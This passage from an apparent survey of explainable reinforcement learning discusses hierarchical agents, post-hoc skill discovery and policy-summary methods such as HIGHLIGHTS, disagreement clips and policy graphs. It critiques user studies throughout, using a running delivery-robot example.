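Suppose the robot turns away from the customer's door on the third step of the long route. The supervisor may want to know why the robot took the long route, and the answer is that the parcel is fragile and the floor is wet. Or the supervisor may want to know why the long route includes that turn, and the answer is that the corridor bends there. These questions can be answered separately for a hierarchical agent because one policy chooses the skill and another chooses the movements.

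The separation is incomplete, though. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) discusses how to divide the value of a step by when the reward arrives: during the step, during the rest of the current skill, or after the skill ends. For the robot's charging step, these parts are −1, 0 and 12, so all the positive value comes after the skill ends.

The reason for a movement can also lie outside the skill it belongs to. If the robot can dock on either side of the charger, and docking on the left saves a step on the way to the long corridor, it should go left because of what it will do next. A robot that ignored the rewards that come after docking would choose whichever side was quicker to reach. The paper warns that the rewards after a subroutine ends may be very difficult to learn, since they depend on much more than that subroutine.

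### A goal as context for a movement

In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) designed an agent to address both questions. An upper controller picks a goal and a lower controller picks movements towards it. Each controller can have separate Q-values for each type of reward, so an explainer can show the trade-offs behind both the goal and the movement. In their experiment, however, only the lower controller has separate Q-values. The upper controller's reward is a single number, so its Q-values show how the goals rank but not the trade-offs behind the ranking.

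In an experiment by Rietz and colleagues, an agent had to visit two targets in a 12-metre-wide arena, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle on the left. They first trained an agent without a hierarchy and placed it midway between the targets. It slightly preferred to go east, and the obstacle contributed little to its values. An observer could take this to mean either that the agent was heading for the right-hand target or that it would take one step east and then turn back past the obstacle. In the second case, the low obstacle values would be worrying. When the experimenters changed the state to mark the right-hand target as already visited, the obstacle values rose.

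They then kept the hierarchical agent in one position and changed only its goal. With the obstacle between the agent and the goal, it preferred to move south, mainly to avoid the penalty for coming too close. With the goal on the other side, it preferred east and the obstacle hardly mattered. A step east led to the same place in both cases, but its obstacle component was ten times as large in the first because of where the agent would go afterwards.

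This shows that one movement can need different explanations under different goals. Rietz and colleagues ran no user study, so it is unknown whether these explanations help people. They also designed the hierarchy and the types of reward by hand. The lower controller has ten steps of 0.25 metres to reach a goal, so a goal gives context for at most the next 2.5 metres. Explaining the delivery robot's charging step would need more context than its current skill, because the reason for that step lies in the next skill.

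Rietz and colleagues point out another problem with explanations based on learned values. A small obstacle value may reflect a learned prediction that the agent will avoid the obstacle, or it may mean that the agent hasn't yet learned about the penalty. In their experiment, the lower controller's values kept changing drastically long after the agent had begun to succeed almost every time. Explanations from different points in training could therefore differ even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

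### A decision tree over skills

*SkillTree* (2024) makes the choice of skill readable and leaves the movements to a neural network. Wen, Li and colleagues start with recordings of a robot arm doing various tasks, cut them into segments of equal length, and train a network to match each segment to one of 8 or 16 codes, each standing for a skill. Another network, the low-level policy, learns to reproduce the actions in a segment from its code and the current state. A decision tree then picks a new code at fixed intervals.

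Ordinary decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because a small change to a test either has no effect or switches the branch. SkillTree therefore begins with a soft tree, in which each node computes a probability of branching left:

$$p_{\text{left}} = \sigma(\omega x + \phi)$$

Here x is the state, ω and φ are numbers that training can adjust gradually, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. After training, Wen and colleagues record the soft tree's choices and use them to fit an ordinary tree with six levels and at most 64 leaves.

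They tested it on long tasks, such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle, and turning on a burner and a light. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed. SPiRL is an earlier method that uses a neural network to choose among skills, and CART is an ordinary decision tree trained to imitate SPiRL.

| Method | Leaves | Kitchen, first task | Kitchen, second task | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
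| SPiRL | none | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 |
| CART | 949–998 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree | 64 | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, fitted to better runs only | 64 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A tree over skills did far better than an ordinary tree about fifteen times its size. It beat the neural network in the office task, but elsewhere only when Wen and colleagues first discarded the less successful runs. Even a three-level tree, which has at most eight leaves, completed an average of 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen task.

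A person can follow that small tree from top to bottom. But its tests concern the positions of the arm and objects, so a reader learns which positions lead to skill 7 but not why skill 7 is worth choosing there. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the low-level policy remains opaque. By contrast, Rietz and colleagues' experiment explains the movements but not the choice of goal.

### Skills found after training

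Many agents have no built-in skills, but an analyst can look for skills in their behaviour. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, did this for agents that had learned Q-values in Atari games. They recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, then mapped the states with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. They coloured the map by features such as the ball's position and looked for clusters with a clear entrance and exit.

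In Breakout, three clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it had finished the tunnel. In Seaquest, the agent had a refuelling skill that it could start from two regions, depending on its oxygen level, but always finished in the same cluster. It had learned the skill imperfectly and sometimes surfaced for air too early.

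These maps are better evidence of a strategy than a saliency map that highlights a tunnel, because they show what the agent did over many steps. They still don't show what it would do if somebody moved the bricks, which is how Atrey and colleagues tested explanations about tunnels.

Zahavy and colleagues also automated the search. Their algorithm groups states that are close on the map, have similar values and occur near each other in time. It then defines a skill by the cluster $c_i$ where it starts and the cluster $c_j$ where it ends:

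$$\sigma_{i,j} = \langle c_i,\ \pi_{i,j},\ c_j \rangle$$

This looks like an option, except that the model never specifies the internal policy $\pi_{i,j}$. It estimates from the recordings how often the agent went from one cluster to another, how long that took and how much reward the agent collected on the way.

They chose among models with 15 to 25 clusters using four criteria: how well the model reproduced the agent's values, how compact the clusters were, how rarely the agent moved between clusters, and how few different exits each cluster had. None of 10,000 models with random clusters beat the chosen one. But the last two criteria favour long skills with predictable endings, so the result is tidy partly because of how the model was selected.

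The way states are described also affects the clusters. In a maze where the agent fetched a ball and returned the same way, clustering by position mixed the outward trip with the return. Clustering separated the two trips only after the researchers changed the coordinates to reflect whether the agent had reached the ball.

Their model also drops any transition with a probability below 0.1. If one parcel in a hundred was fragile and the model put all the delivery robot's visits to the junction in one cluster, it would drop the long route. It would keep the long route if fragile parcels had their own cluster, because that route would be the cluster's only exit.

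### States that a policy passes through

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, explain a policy by its intermediate goals, which they call strategic states. They first find the most likely path between every two states when the agent follows its policy. They then group states into meta-states, whose members are connected by likely paths. Within a meta-state Φ, they score each state s by how many of the paths leading out of Φ pass through it:

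$$C(s,\Phi) = \sum_{\substack{s'\in\Phi \\ s'\neq s}}\ \sum_{s''\notin\Phi} \mathbb{1}\left[s \in T(s',s'')\right]$$

Here $T(s',s'')$ is the set of states on the most likely path from $s'$ to $s''$. The strategic states are high-scoring states that are also far apart.

In a grid divided into four rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. Doors would also matter under random movement, but their ranking reflects the policy. In two of the rooms, the top-ranked door was the one that led directly to the goal room.

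Some strategic states do not look like sensible goals. In a game where the agent has to go through a door, one strategic state had the agent facing the door from a distance, although a person might expect it to move closer. Luss and colleagues respond that the strategic state "is explaining the policy and not human intuition". That is a fair defence, but they also chose the number of meta-states so that the results would make sense to people.

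For larger games, Luss and colleagues consider only states within a few moves of the starting position, eight moves in their small version of Pacman. They trained one Pacman agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. In a user study, people saw explanations of these agents and chose between "Eat", "Hunt" and "Unclear". Each person answered ten questions with strategic states and ten with rules from VIPER, a method that imitates a policy with a decision tree. They received 37 responses and removed five as probable duplicates.

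People identified the policy significantly more often with strategic states than with rules (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" for less than 5% of the strategic-state explanations and more than 25% of the rule explanations. The study suggests that intermediate goals are easier to understand than rules for individual actions. However, it did not compare strategic states with watching the agent play, and participants knew the two possible objectives in advance.

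### Showing people a skill

Towers used Zahavy and colleagues' skills to make videos. To explain what an agent is doing in a given state, he tried three kinds:

- a similar-state video finds the most similar state in a memory of past play and shows the next 50 frames, lasting five seconds;
- a skill video identifies the agent's current skill and shows an earlier example of it, which may include what happens before the state in question;
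- a plan video adds a written description of the skill to the skill video.

In a survey, 26 university students compared these explanations with two kinds of saliency map in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements, for example about whether they understood how the agent worked and could predict its next action. They also saw pairs of explanations for the same state and chose which one fitted each statement better.

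| Explanation | Average rating | Preferred to a saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-state video | 3.5 | 63% |
| Skill video | 3.3 | 87% |
| Plan video | 4.0 | 100% |
| Saliency maps | 2.5 | |

On average, people preferred the videos in 83.3% of the comparisons with saliency maps. The figures for individual pairs are all multiples of a sixth, such as 17%, 67% and 83%. Answers from 26 people could not produce most of these percentages (17% would be 4.4 people), so each comparison may rest on far fewer answers.

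Most participants had no preference between the similar-state and skill videos, so the survey gives little reason to think that cutting a video where a skill begins and ends makes it more helpful than showing the next five seconds. The plan videos were the skill videos with text added, and the text made a clearer difference.

Towers then checked whether the discovered skills were coherent. He labelled four episodes of Breakout by hand with three skills: waiting for the ball, moving left to hit it and moving right to hit it. To compare two examples of a skill, he used an algorithm that biologists use to match DNA sequences. It finds the best-matching run of actions, adding 1 for each match and subtracting 1 for each action it skips. Dividing the total by the length of the shorter example gives a score between 0 and 1.

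For the hand-labelled skills, two examples of the same skill scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on average, and examples of different skills scored between 0.33 and 0.41. The discovered skills were much less distinct. Examples of skill 0 were more similar to examples of skill 1 (0.64) than to each other (0.60), and the same was true of skill 2 (0.54 against 0.49). Some discovered skills lasted a single action and others several hundred.

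So people liked the videos even though the behaviour they showed barely counted as skills. Towers acknowledges that the survey asked only for opinions and did not test whether anyone understood the agent. He suggests that people may prefer any view of the agent's likely future to a map of what it responds to, even when the skills are flawed.

### The same result by other movements

Under Towers's score, two stretches of behaviour count as alike if their actions match. This works for a skill like "moving left to hit the ball" but works badly for tunnel-digging, because the order of left and right moves depends on where the ball goes. Two examples of tunnel-digging could therefore get a low score even though both ended with a finished tunnel.

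Recent work on learning options mostly defines them by their results. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, treat opening a door as the same skill whatever the colour of the door or the shape of the key. Bagaria and colleagues give the example of someone learning to ride a bicycle, who wants to recreate the balance and speed of their first success but doesn't care about the weather or the colour of their T-shirt.

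Their algorithm therefore tries to identify which features of a success matter. When the agent reaches an unusually novel state, the algorithm estimates which parts of the image made it novel. It then creates an option whose termination condition depends only on those parts. The agent can therefore complete the same option in very different states. For example, it can pick up a cup from a table wherever the other objects are.

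Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set out when two results should count as the same option. Their method looks only at the first and last states of a segment, so two ways of getting from one to the other can share an option. Let $\phi_\omega(s,g)$ be the option for reaching target g from state s, and $\Pi^*(s,g)$ the set of best first actions. They require that

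$$\phi_\omega(s,g) = \phi_\omega(s,g') \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi^*(s,g) = \Pi^*(s,g')$$

Two targets may share an option only if the agent should set off towards them in the same way. An earlier method, HIQL, grouped targets by their value, so two targets equally far away in opposite directions could share an option. Another, OPAL, tried to reproduce the exact actions, so it could assign different options to two trips with the same result. Wibault and colleagues also want to merge options whose differences don't matter. For example, moving two metres down a maze can be the same option wherever the agent starts.

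The condition is about what matters for control, which may not be what a person is asking about. The robot's short and long routes both end with the parcel delivered to the customer's door. If only the result counts, they are two ways of carrying out one skill, "deliver the parcel". That description is enough for a customer who wants to know whether the parcel will come, but a supervisor worried about slips needs to compare the routes, and the description treats them as the same. An explainer should therefore include in the result whatever the question is about, which here means the risk to the parcel as well as its destination.

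### Options that last one step or do everything

An agent that learns its own options may learn useless ones. If every option lasts one step, choosing an option is the same as choosing an action, so explaining the option adds nothing to explaining the action. If one option carries out the whole task, the upper policy has no choices to explain, and all the behaviour needs explaining at the lower level.

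Duration alone does not determine whether an option is useful. The robot's charging option lasts only one step because one step fills the battery. It is still a good skill, since it has a recognisable result and makes another option available. A single step along a corridor usually has no such result.

Wibault and colleagues avoid the collapse by training on segments of fixed length, as Wen and colleagues do, but this makes the boundaries between segments arbitrary. In SkillTree's kitchen environment, the tree often picked the same skill several times in a row to complete one subtask, so what a person would call one skill was several choices. Once trained, Wibault and colleagues' agent picks a new option at every step, so the option can shift gradually. An explainer would have to look for stretches where the chosen option stays roughly the same, and decide how much change marks the start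 of a new skill.

### What a label describes

SkillTree identifies its skills by number. To find out what each skill did, Wen and colleagues forced the agent to use one skill throughout and recorded which subtasks the agent completed. A single skill could complete several subtasks, with different success rates. A label such as "open the microwave" would therefore describe a skill's most frequent result at best, and would be wrong whenever the tree used that skill for something else.

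Their test is a good way to check any label. An engineer who has labelled a robot's skill "go to the charger" can start it from many places and count how often the robot reaches the charger. Separating things that usually appear together also helps. If the charger has always stood beside the lift, the skill might actually be "go to the lift", and the engineer would have to move one of them to find out.

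Bagaria and colleagues' options seem easier to label, because the termination condition shows which parts of the image count as success. But this condition also supplies the reward for training the internal policy, and a policy can learn something other than what its reward describes. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. The termination condition specifies when the option should stop, but finding out what the policy does still requires running the option in new situations.

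### When hierarchy helps

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) claim in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that some hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour but others do not, which is a more limited claim than the common one that hierarchy makes agents interpretable. When the behaviour is interpretable, the benefit can be large. A person can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" much more easily than the forces on a robot's joints, and can correct the plan at that level.

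Wibault and colleagues' agent chooses among options, but each option is an unnamed point in a continuous space. Similar behaviours form clusters in that space, which gives an analyst somewhere to start. The analyst still has to work out what the clusters mean, much as Zahavy and colleagues did for agents without any hierarchy. The advantage of built-in options is that the agent uses them to act, whereas skills found afterwards may exist only in the analyst's model.

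Klissarov and colleagues also warn that abstraction can hide important details, as it does in software. Suppose the robot's long route goes through a busy doorway, and the robot has learned an internal policy for that route that doesn't slow down there. "It took the long route to protect the parcel" correctly explains why the robot chose that skill, but would not alert the supervisor to the danger at the doorway.

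## Summaries of a whole policy

A policy summary, such as a few video clips or a diagram, is meant to convey briefly how an agent behaves across situations. For example, before letting a delivery robot work unattended, its supervisor needs to know how it behaves at doorways, on wet floors and wherever else it might go. Watching it for a week would take too long and show mostly empty corridors. Every summary leaves out most of what the agent does, so what the supervisor learns depends heavily on how the explainer decides what to keep.

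### Clips of the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the states in which the choice of action matters most. They score each state by its importance, an idea that Saulières traces to work by Clouse in 1996:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The score is high if a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. For example, a car that misses a motorway exit faces a long detour, while one that misses a turn in a city can often take the next.

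The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. It runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of each state as it comes up.
2. It keeps five states. After that, a new state gets in only if it scores higher than the least important of the five, which it replaces.
3. For each state it saves a clip of 40 states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers see how the agent got there and what happened next.
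4. After adding a state it ignores the next 50, so that the clips don't overlap.

Ignoring 50 states can exclude a better choice. The algorithm always adds the first state of the first game, so it would miss a far more important state 20 steps later. A similar state will usually appear in another game, but a rare state may not.

The five clips may also show nearly the same thing. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary because it is different from the others. Somebody has to choose how to measure the similarity between states.

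Amir and Amir tested the summaries on Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents and picked one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. For comparison, some summaries showed random clips and others showed the first clips of the agent's play.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
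|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| Variant against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| Variant against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 48 | 4.2 |

If people chose correctly half the time with one method, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean about 70% with the other, and 12.09 would mean about 92%. The largest ratio is due as much to the first clips as to HIGHLIGHTS. Those clips were particularly misleading for the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. Random clips are the harder comparison. HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only for the middle pair in the first experiment, but for all three pairs in the second.

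The variant helped most with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often explained their choice by citing a single clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. They identified the weaker agent correctly, but a strong agent sometimes gets caught too, and the clips don't show how often this happens. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is.

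In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it omits.

### A dock edge and a junction

Suppose the delivery robot also passes a loading dock, where it can keep to the inside of the walkway, keep to the middle, or drive off the edge. With an ordinary parcel, the Q-values there and at the junction are:

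| Place | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock edge | 12, 11.5, −20 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Junction | 14, 12 | 2 | 2 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the dock far above the junction. But almost any trained robot stays on the walkway, so a clip of the dock would do little to distinguish this robot from others. In a building with five docks, each of the five clips might show a dock. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense where many actions are available, because the agent will never consider the worst one.

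Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, instead use the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up, which they credit to Huber and colleagues. This measure ranks the junction first, but the gap at the dock is small only because two safe actions there are almost equally good. The gap at the junction could shrink for the same reason. If the robot could also wait there for one step, which would be worth 13, the gap would fall from 2 to 1, although the choice between the routes would matter as much as before. A supervisor worried about expensive accidents would want to see the dock, while one who wants to know how this robot weighs time against slips would want to see the junction.

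Both measures rely on the agent's own Q-values. If the robot had never learned that the edge was dangerous, its values for all three actions might be close together, and the summary would omit the dock when the supervisor most needed to see it. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, which would help if some of them had learned about the edge.

Neither measure can pick out a rare situation, such as a fragile parcel at the junction, if it never comes up in the simulations.

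### Searching for unusual situations

Instead of waiting for rare events, an explainer can change where the agent starts. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an evolutionary algorithm that varies the starting states and keeps those whose trajectories score best. For a trajectory τ and the collection $\mathcal{T}$ found so far, the score is

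$$F(\tau,\mathcal{T}) = D_g(\tau,\mathcal{T}) + \min_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau)\\ C(\tau)\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t)\\ C(t)\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert$$

Here $D_g$ is the distance to the most similar trajectory in the collection, $D_l$ is the share of all positions that the trajectory visits, and $C$ is the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took. Altmann and colleagues are interested in trajectories where the agent hesitates between actions. But their formula gives a higher score for any difference in certainty, so a trajectory where the agent is unusually confident can score as well as one where it is unusually hesitant.

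In grid worlds, the chosen trajectories scored significantly better than random ones on a computed measure of how faithfully they represented the policy. In continuous control tasks, the method was most informative about policies early in their training. But as defined, it varies only the agent's position. It would start the delivery robot in unusual parts of the building but never give it a fragile parcel, unless an engineer added the parcel to what the algorithm can change. The clips also don't show how often the agent would get into such situations on its own.

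### Good moments, bad moments and typical ones

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several reasons for including a moment:

- frequency, meaning how often the agent has visited the state;
- certainty, meaning how far the agent has concentrated on one action there instead of spreading its choices evenly;
- value, where a maximum is a state worth at least as much as every state the agent has reached directly from it, and a minimum is worth no more than any of them;
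- sequences, meaning likely paths from a minimum to a maximum.

In one study, three agents learned to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach a lilypad. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad, and learned to stay out of the water altogether.

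Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side, and rated how far each agent could get in the game and how much help it needed. The table gives the distance between these relative ratings and the agents' actual performance for nine of the eleven kinds of summary, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

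| Clips shown | Level reached | Help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Viewers shown only frequent situations judged the levels accurately but judged poorly who needed help, and those shown only infrequent situations did the reverse. Mixing the two worked well for both judgments. Mixing all six types did not, and it left people the least confident, perhaps because they couldn't tell what the clips had in common. A single sequence did nearly as well as the best mixtures and left people the most confident.

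Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. Clips of decisions the agent was certain about are a partial exception. Viewers who saw them ranked the agents accurately but were badly wrong about where the overcautious agent spent its time.

The results for the agent that avoided water are hard to use. Participants also marked the parts of the game where each player needed practice, and the experimenters judged these answers by the number of deaths in each part. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so a participant who correctly saw that it needed practice there would have been counted as wrong.

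### Examples from which a learner could rebuild the policy

An explainer can also choose the examples as a set, according to what a viewer could infer from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the k examples T from which a learner M would reconstruct the policy most accurately:

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi^*\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad |T| = k$$

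Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the learner's reconstruction, and ρ measures how similar they are. The result depends on how the learner generalises. An imitation learner predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers which rewards would make the agent's choices optimal, then plans with those rewards.

For the second kind of learner, each choice narrows down the possible rewards. Suppose a viewer knows that the delivery robot loses 1 point per step and wants to infer the penalty p for a slip. If the robot takes the short route with an ordinary parcel, then −4 − 0.2p ≥ −8, so p is at most 20 for ordinary parcels. If it takes the long route with a fragile parcel, p is at least 20 for fragile ones. The actual penalties, 10 for ordinary parcels and 30 for fragile ones, fit these limits. Another ordinary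 delivery at the same junction would add nothing, so the next example in a summary for this learner should be a fragile one. The inference assumes that the robot chooses the best route for its rewards.

In simulations by Lage and colleagues, a learner generally reconstructed the agent's policy most accurately from examples chosen for that learner. They then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict the agent's actions in nine new states. One task used a simulator of HIV treatment, with disguised names for the drugs and blood tests, and the other used a grid of coloured tiles.

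| Task | Examples chosen for imitation | Examples chosen for inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described matching the new patient to similar ones, and only one person described inferring a goal. In the grid, 27% described inferring the agent's goal and 15% described matching. Those who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who matched, whichever summary they had seen. People chose their own strategies, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

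The HIV result comes from favourable conditions, because the experimenters picked examples and test states on which the simulated learners showed the expected advantage. With the right summary, those learners scored between 67% and 100% on the test states, much higher than people did. An optimised summary also leaves out whatever its imagined reader could already predict, which is a problem when the real reader predicts something else.

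### Showing where two agents differ

The same moments may be important for two good agents, and the agents may act alike in them, so their separate summaries can look the same even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir therefore summarise a pair of agents together. They let one agent lead and check at every state what the other would do. When the two disagree, they let the other agent play from that state for a few steps, record where it gets to, and return it to the leader's path. Then they swap the roles and repeat.

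A disagreement may not matter. Two cars can overtake on opposite sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir rank disagreements by the difference between the last states that the two agents reach:

$$\left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

Here $s^L_{+h}$ and $s^D_{+h}$ are the states of the leader and the other agent after h steps. V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

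They tested this on three Frogger agents that all played reasonably well. Each of 74 participants saw either disagreement clips or HIGHLIGHTS clips, and those who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs of agents. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips seem to have distrusted the best agent because in one clip its frog hopped back and forth between logs, which looked indecisive.

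A second study asked 45 people to compare the traits of agents that drove on a motorway. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips in only one of the two comparisons. That result was partly luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent rewarded for keeping its distance happened to show it only in the lane that the other agent was rewarded for using. The evidence that disagreement clips help people identify the better agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people compare agents' traits.

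Suppose a disagreement summary compared the robot that weighs time against slips with the one that always takes the shortest corridor. It would show the junction with a fragile parcel, provided that situation came up in the simulations. It would leave out everything on which the robots agree, so if both drove too fast through the busy doorway, the summary would not show it.

The same approach can show whether an agent has got better or worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent's moves in a small grid. The program then offered a new policy that fitted the corrections, chosen from six trained in advance. Some participants compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, and others on the board where their scores differed most. Among the 280 people analysed, those who saw the contrasting board correctly judged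 72.7% of harmful updates, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same board. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

One extreme board can still mislead, because an update that helps slightly on almost every board but fails badly on one would look harmful. Finding that board also requires a trustworthy score, which designers don't have if they suspect that their reward is wrong.

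### Policies as graphs

A diagram can include the frequencies that clips leave out. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) uses a diagram in which each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, called an abstract state. Each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to the next node. In a diagram for the delivery robot, the arrows from "at the junction with an ordinary parcel" would lead to a clean run with probability 0.8 and to a slip with probability 0.2.

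To form the groups, the method first separates recorded states by the action the policy takes. Within a group c, it scores each yes-or-no feature f by its effect on the value of the state:

$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are their shares of the group. The method splits the group with the largest absolute score and repeats this until no score exceeds a chosen threshold. It then counts how often the agent moved from each group to each other group.

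The square root makes rare features count for less. One step before the junction, the robot moves forward whatever it carries, and the state is worth 13 with an ordinary parcel and 11 with a fragile one. If half the parcels are fragile, the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If only 1% are fragile, the score is 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would split the group in the first case but keep both kinds of parcel together in the second. The graph would then show the robot taking the short route 99% of the time and the long route 1% of the time, as if by chance, although the type of parcel determines the route.

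Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on a simulated production task in which making one item may use up others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Given records from a tenth of the non-terminal states, the method classified features as important or unimportant correctly more than 93% of the time. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the task involved no chance. When chance was involved, the predictions got steadily worse the further ahead they went, because each one averages over all the states in a group. The graphs stayed small even as the number of states grew from 32 to over a billion. Topin and Veloso ran no user study, so it is unknown whether people can use the graphs to predict what an agent will do.

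### Many policies with different trade-offs

When designers care about several objectives, they may train a set of policies and choose among them later. Each policy offers a different trade-off between the expected returns for the objectives, so comparing policies is more informative than looking at one. But the sets are typically large, and each extra objective adds another dimension to the comparison. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) applies policy summarisation to these sets.

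The usual shortcut is to describe each policy by its returns alone, which average over everything the agent does. Suppose half the robot's parcels are fragile, and the designers record only the steps and slips per delivery. One policy sends only the fragile parcels by the long route, and another sends only the ordinary ones that way. Both average 6 steps and 0.1 slips, so the designers can't tell from these figures that the first policy slips only with ordinary parcels and the second only with fragile ones.

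*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a workflow for inspecting policies along the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. The workflow uses numerical measures and visualisations to highlight differences in behaviour that are not apparent from the returns.

They also warn that when designers combine several rewards into one, a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy. For example, the robot's choice at the junction changes when the penalty for a slip passes 20, so it would take the short route every time at 19 and the long route every time at 21. A summary of the policy trained with one of these penalties would therefore be wrong about this junction if applied to the policy trained with the other.

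### Teams of agents

Summarising each member of a team separately can misrepresent what they do together. Suppose two robots share a lift. In 40% of runs only the first takes it, in 35% only the second does, and in 25% both do. The first robot therefore takes the lift in 65% of runs and the second in 60%. Separate summaries of their most likely behaviour would show both taking it, which is the least common of the three outcomes.

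Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise a team's tasks in one diagram. They list the tasks each agent completed, in order, during an episode and merge the lists wherever agents worked on the same task. If one robot fetches a parcel and then helps lift it, while another opens a door, helps with the lift and makes the delivery, the diagram has arrows from "fetch" and "open door" to "lift", and from "lift" to "deliver". It has no arrow between "fetch" and "open door" because the agents act without a shared clock and their records don't show which came first. The diagram keeps the order of each agent's tasks but omits the routes, the waiting and the time each task took.

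In the largest version of each of four test environments, these diagrams had between 7 and 20 nodes on average, while the policy graphs, one per agent, had between 265 and 1,274 nodes in total. This comparison favors the diagrams because each covers one episode, while the graphs cover 100. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, each of the 100 episodes produced a different 8-node diagram. Together, the diagrams had 800 nodes, compared with 534 for the graphs.

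In a user study, 20 people answered questions about who could do a task, who was most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate graphs, but they rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans as tables of tasks and rules about their order, so they stated many of the answers directly. In the search-and-rescue task where every episode was different, three plans would have covered only 3% of the episodes.

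## Summary or single case: which shows what an agent is pursuing

A supervisor who wants to know what the delivery robot is working towards can look at a policy summary or at a case-specific explanation, which explains what the robot did in one situation or episode. A summary covers more situations but can hide the conditions on which the robot's behaviour depends. A case-specific explanation keeps those conditions, but the case may not be typical.

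### How an average can hide a preference

Suppose half the robot's parcels are fragile, and an explainer summarises its choices at the junction by averaging the differences in expected reward between the two routes:

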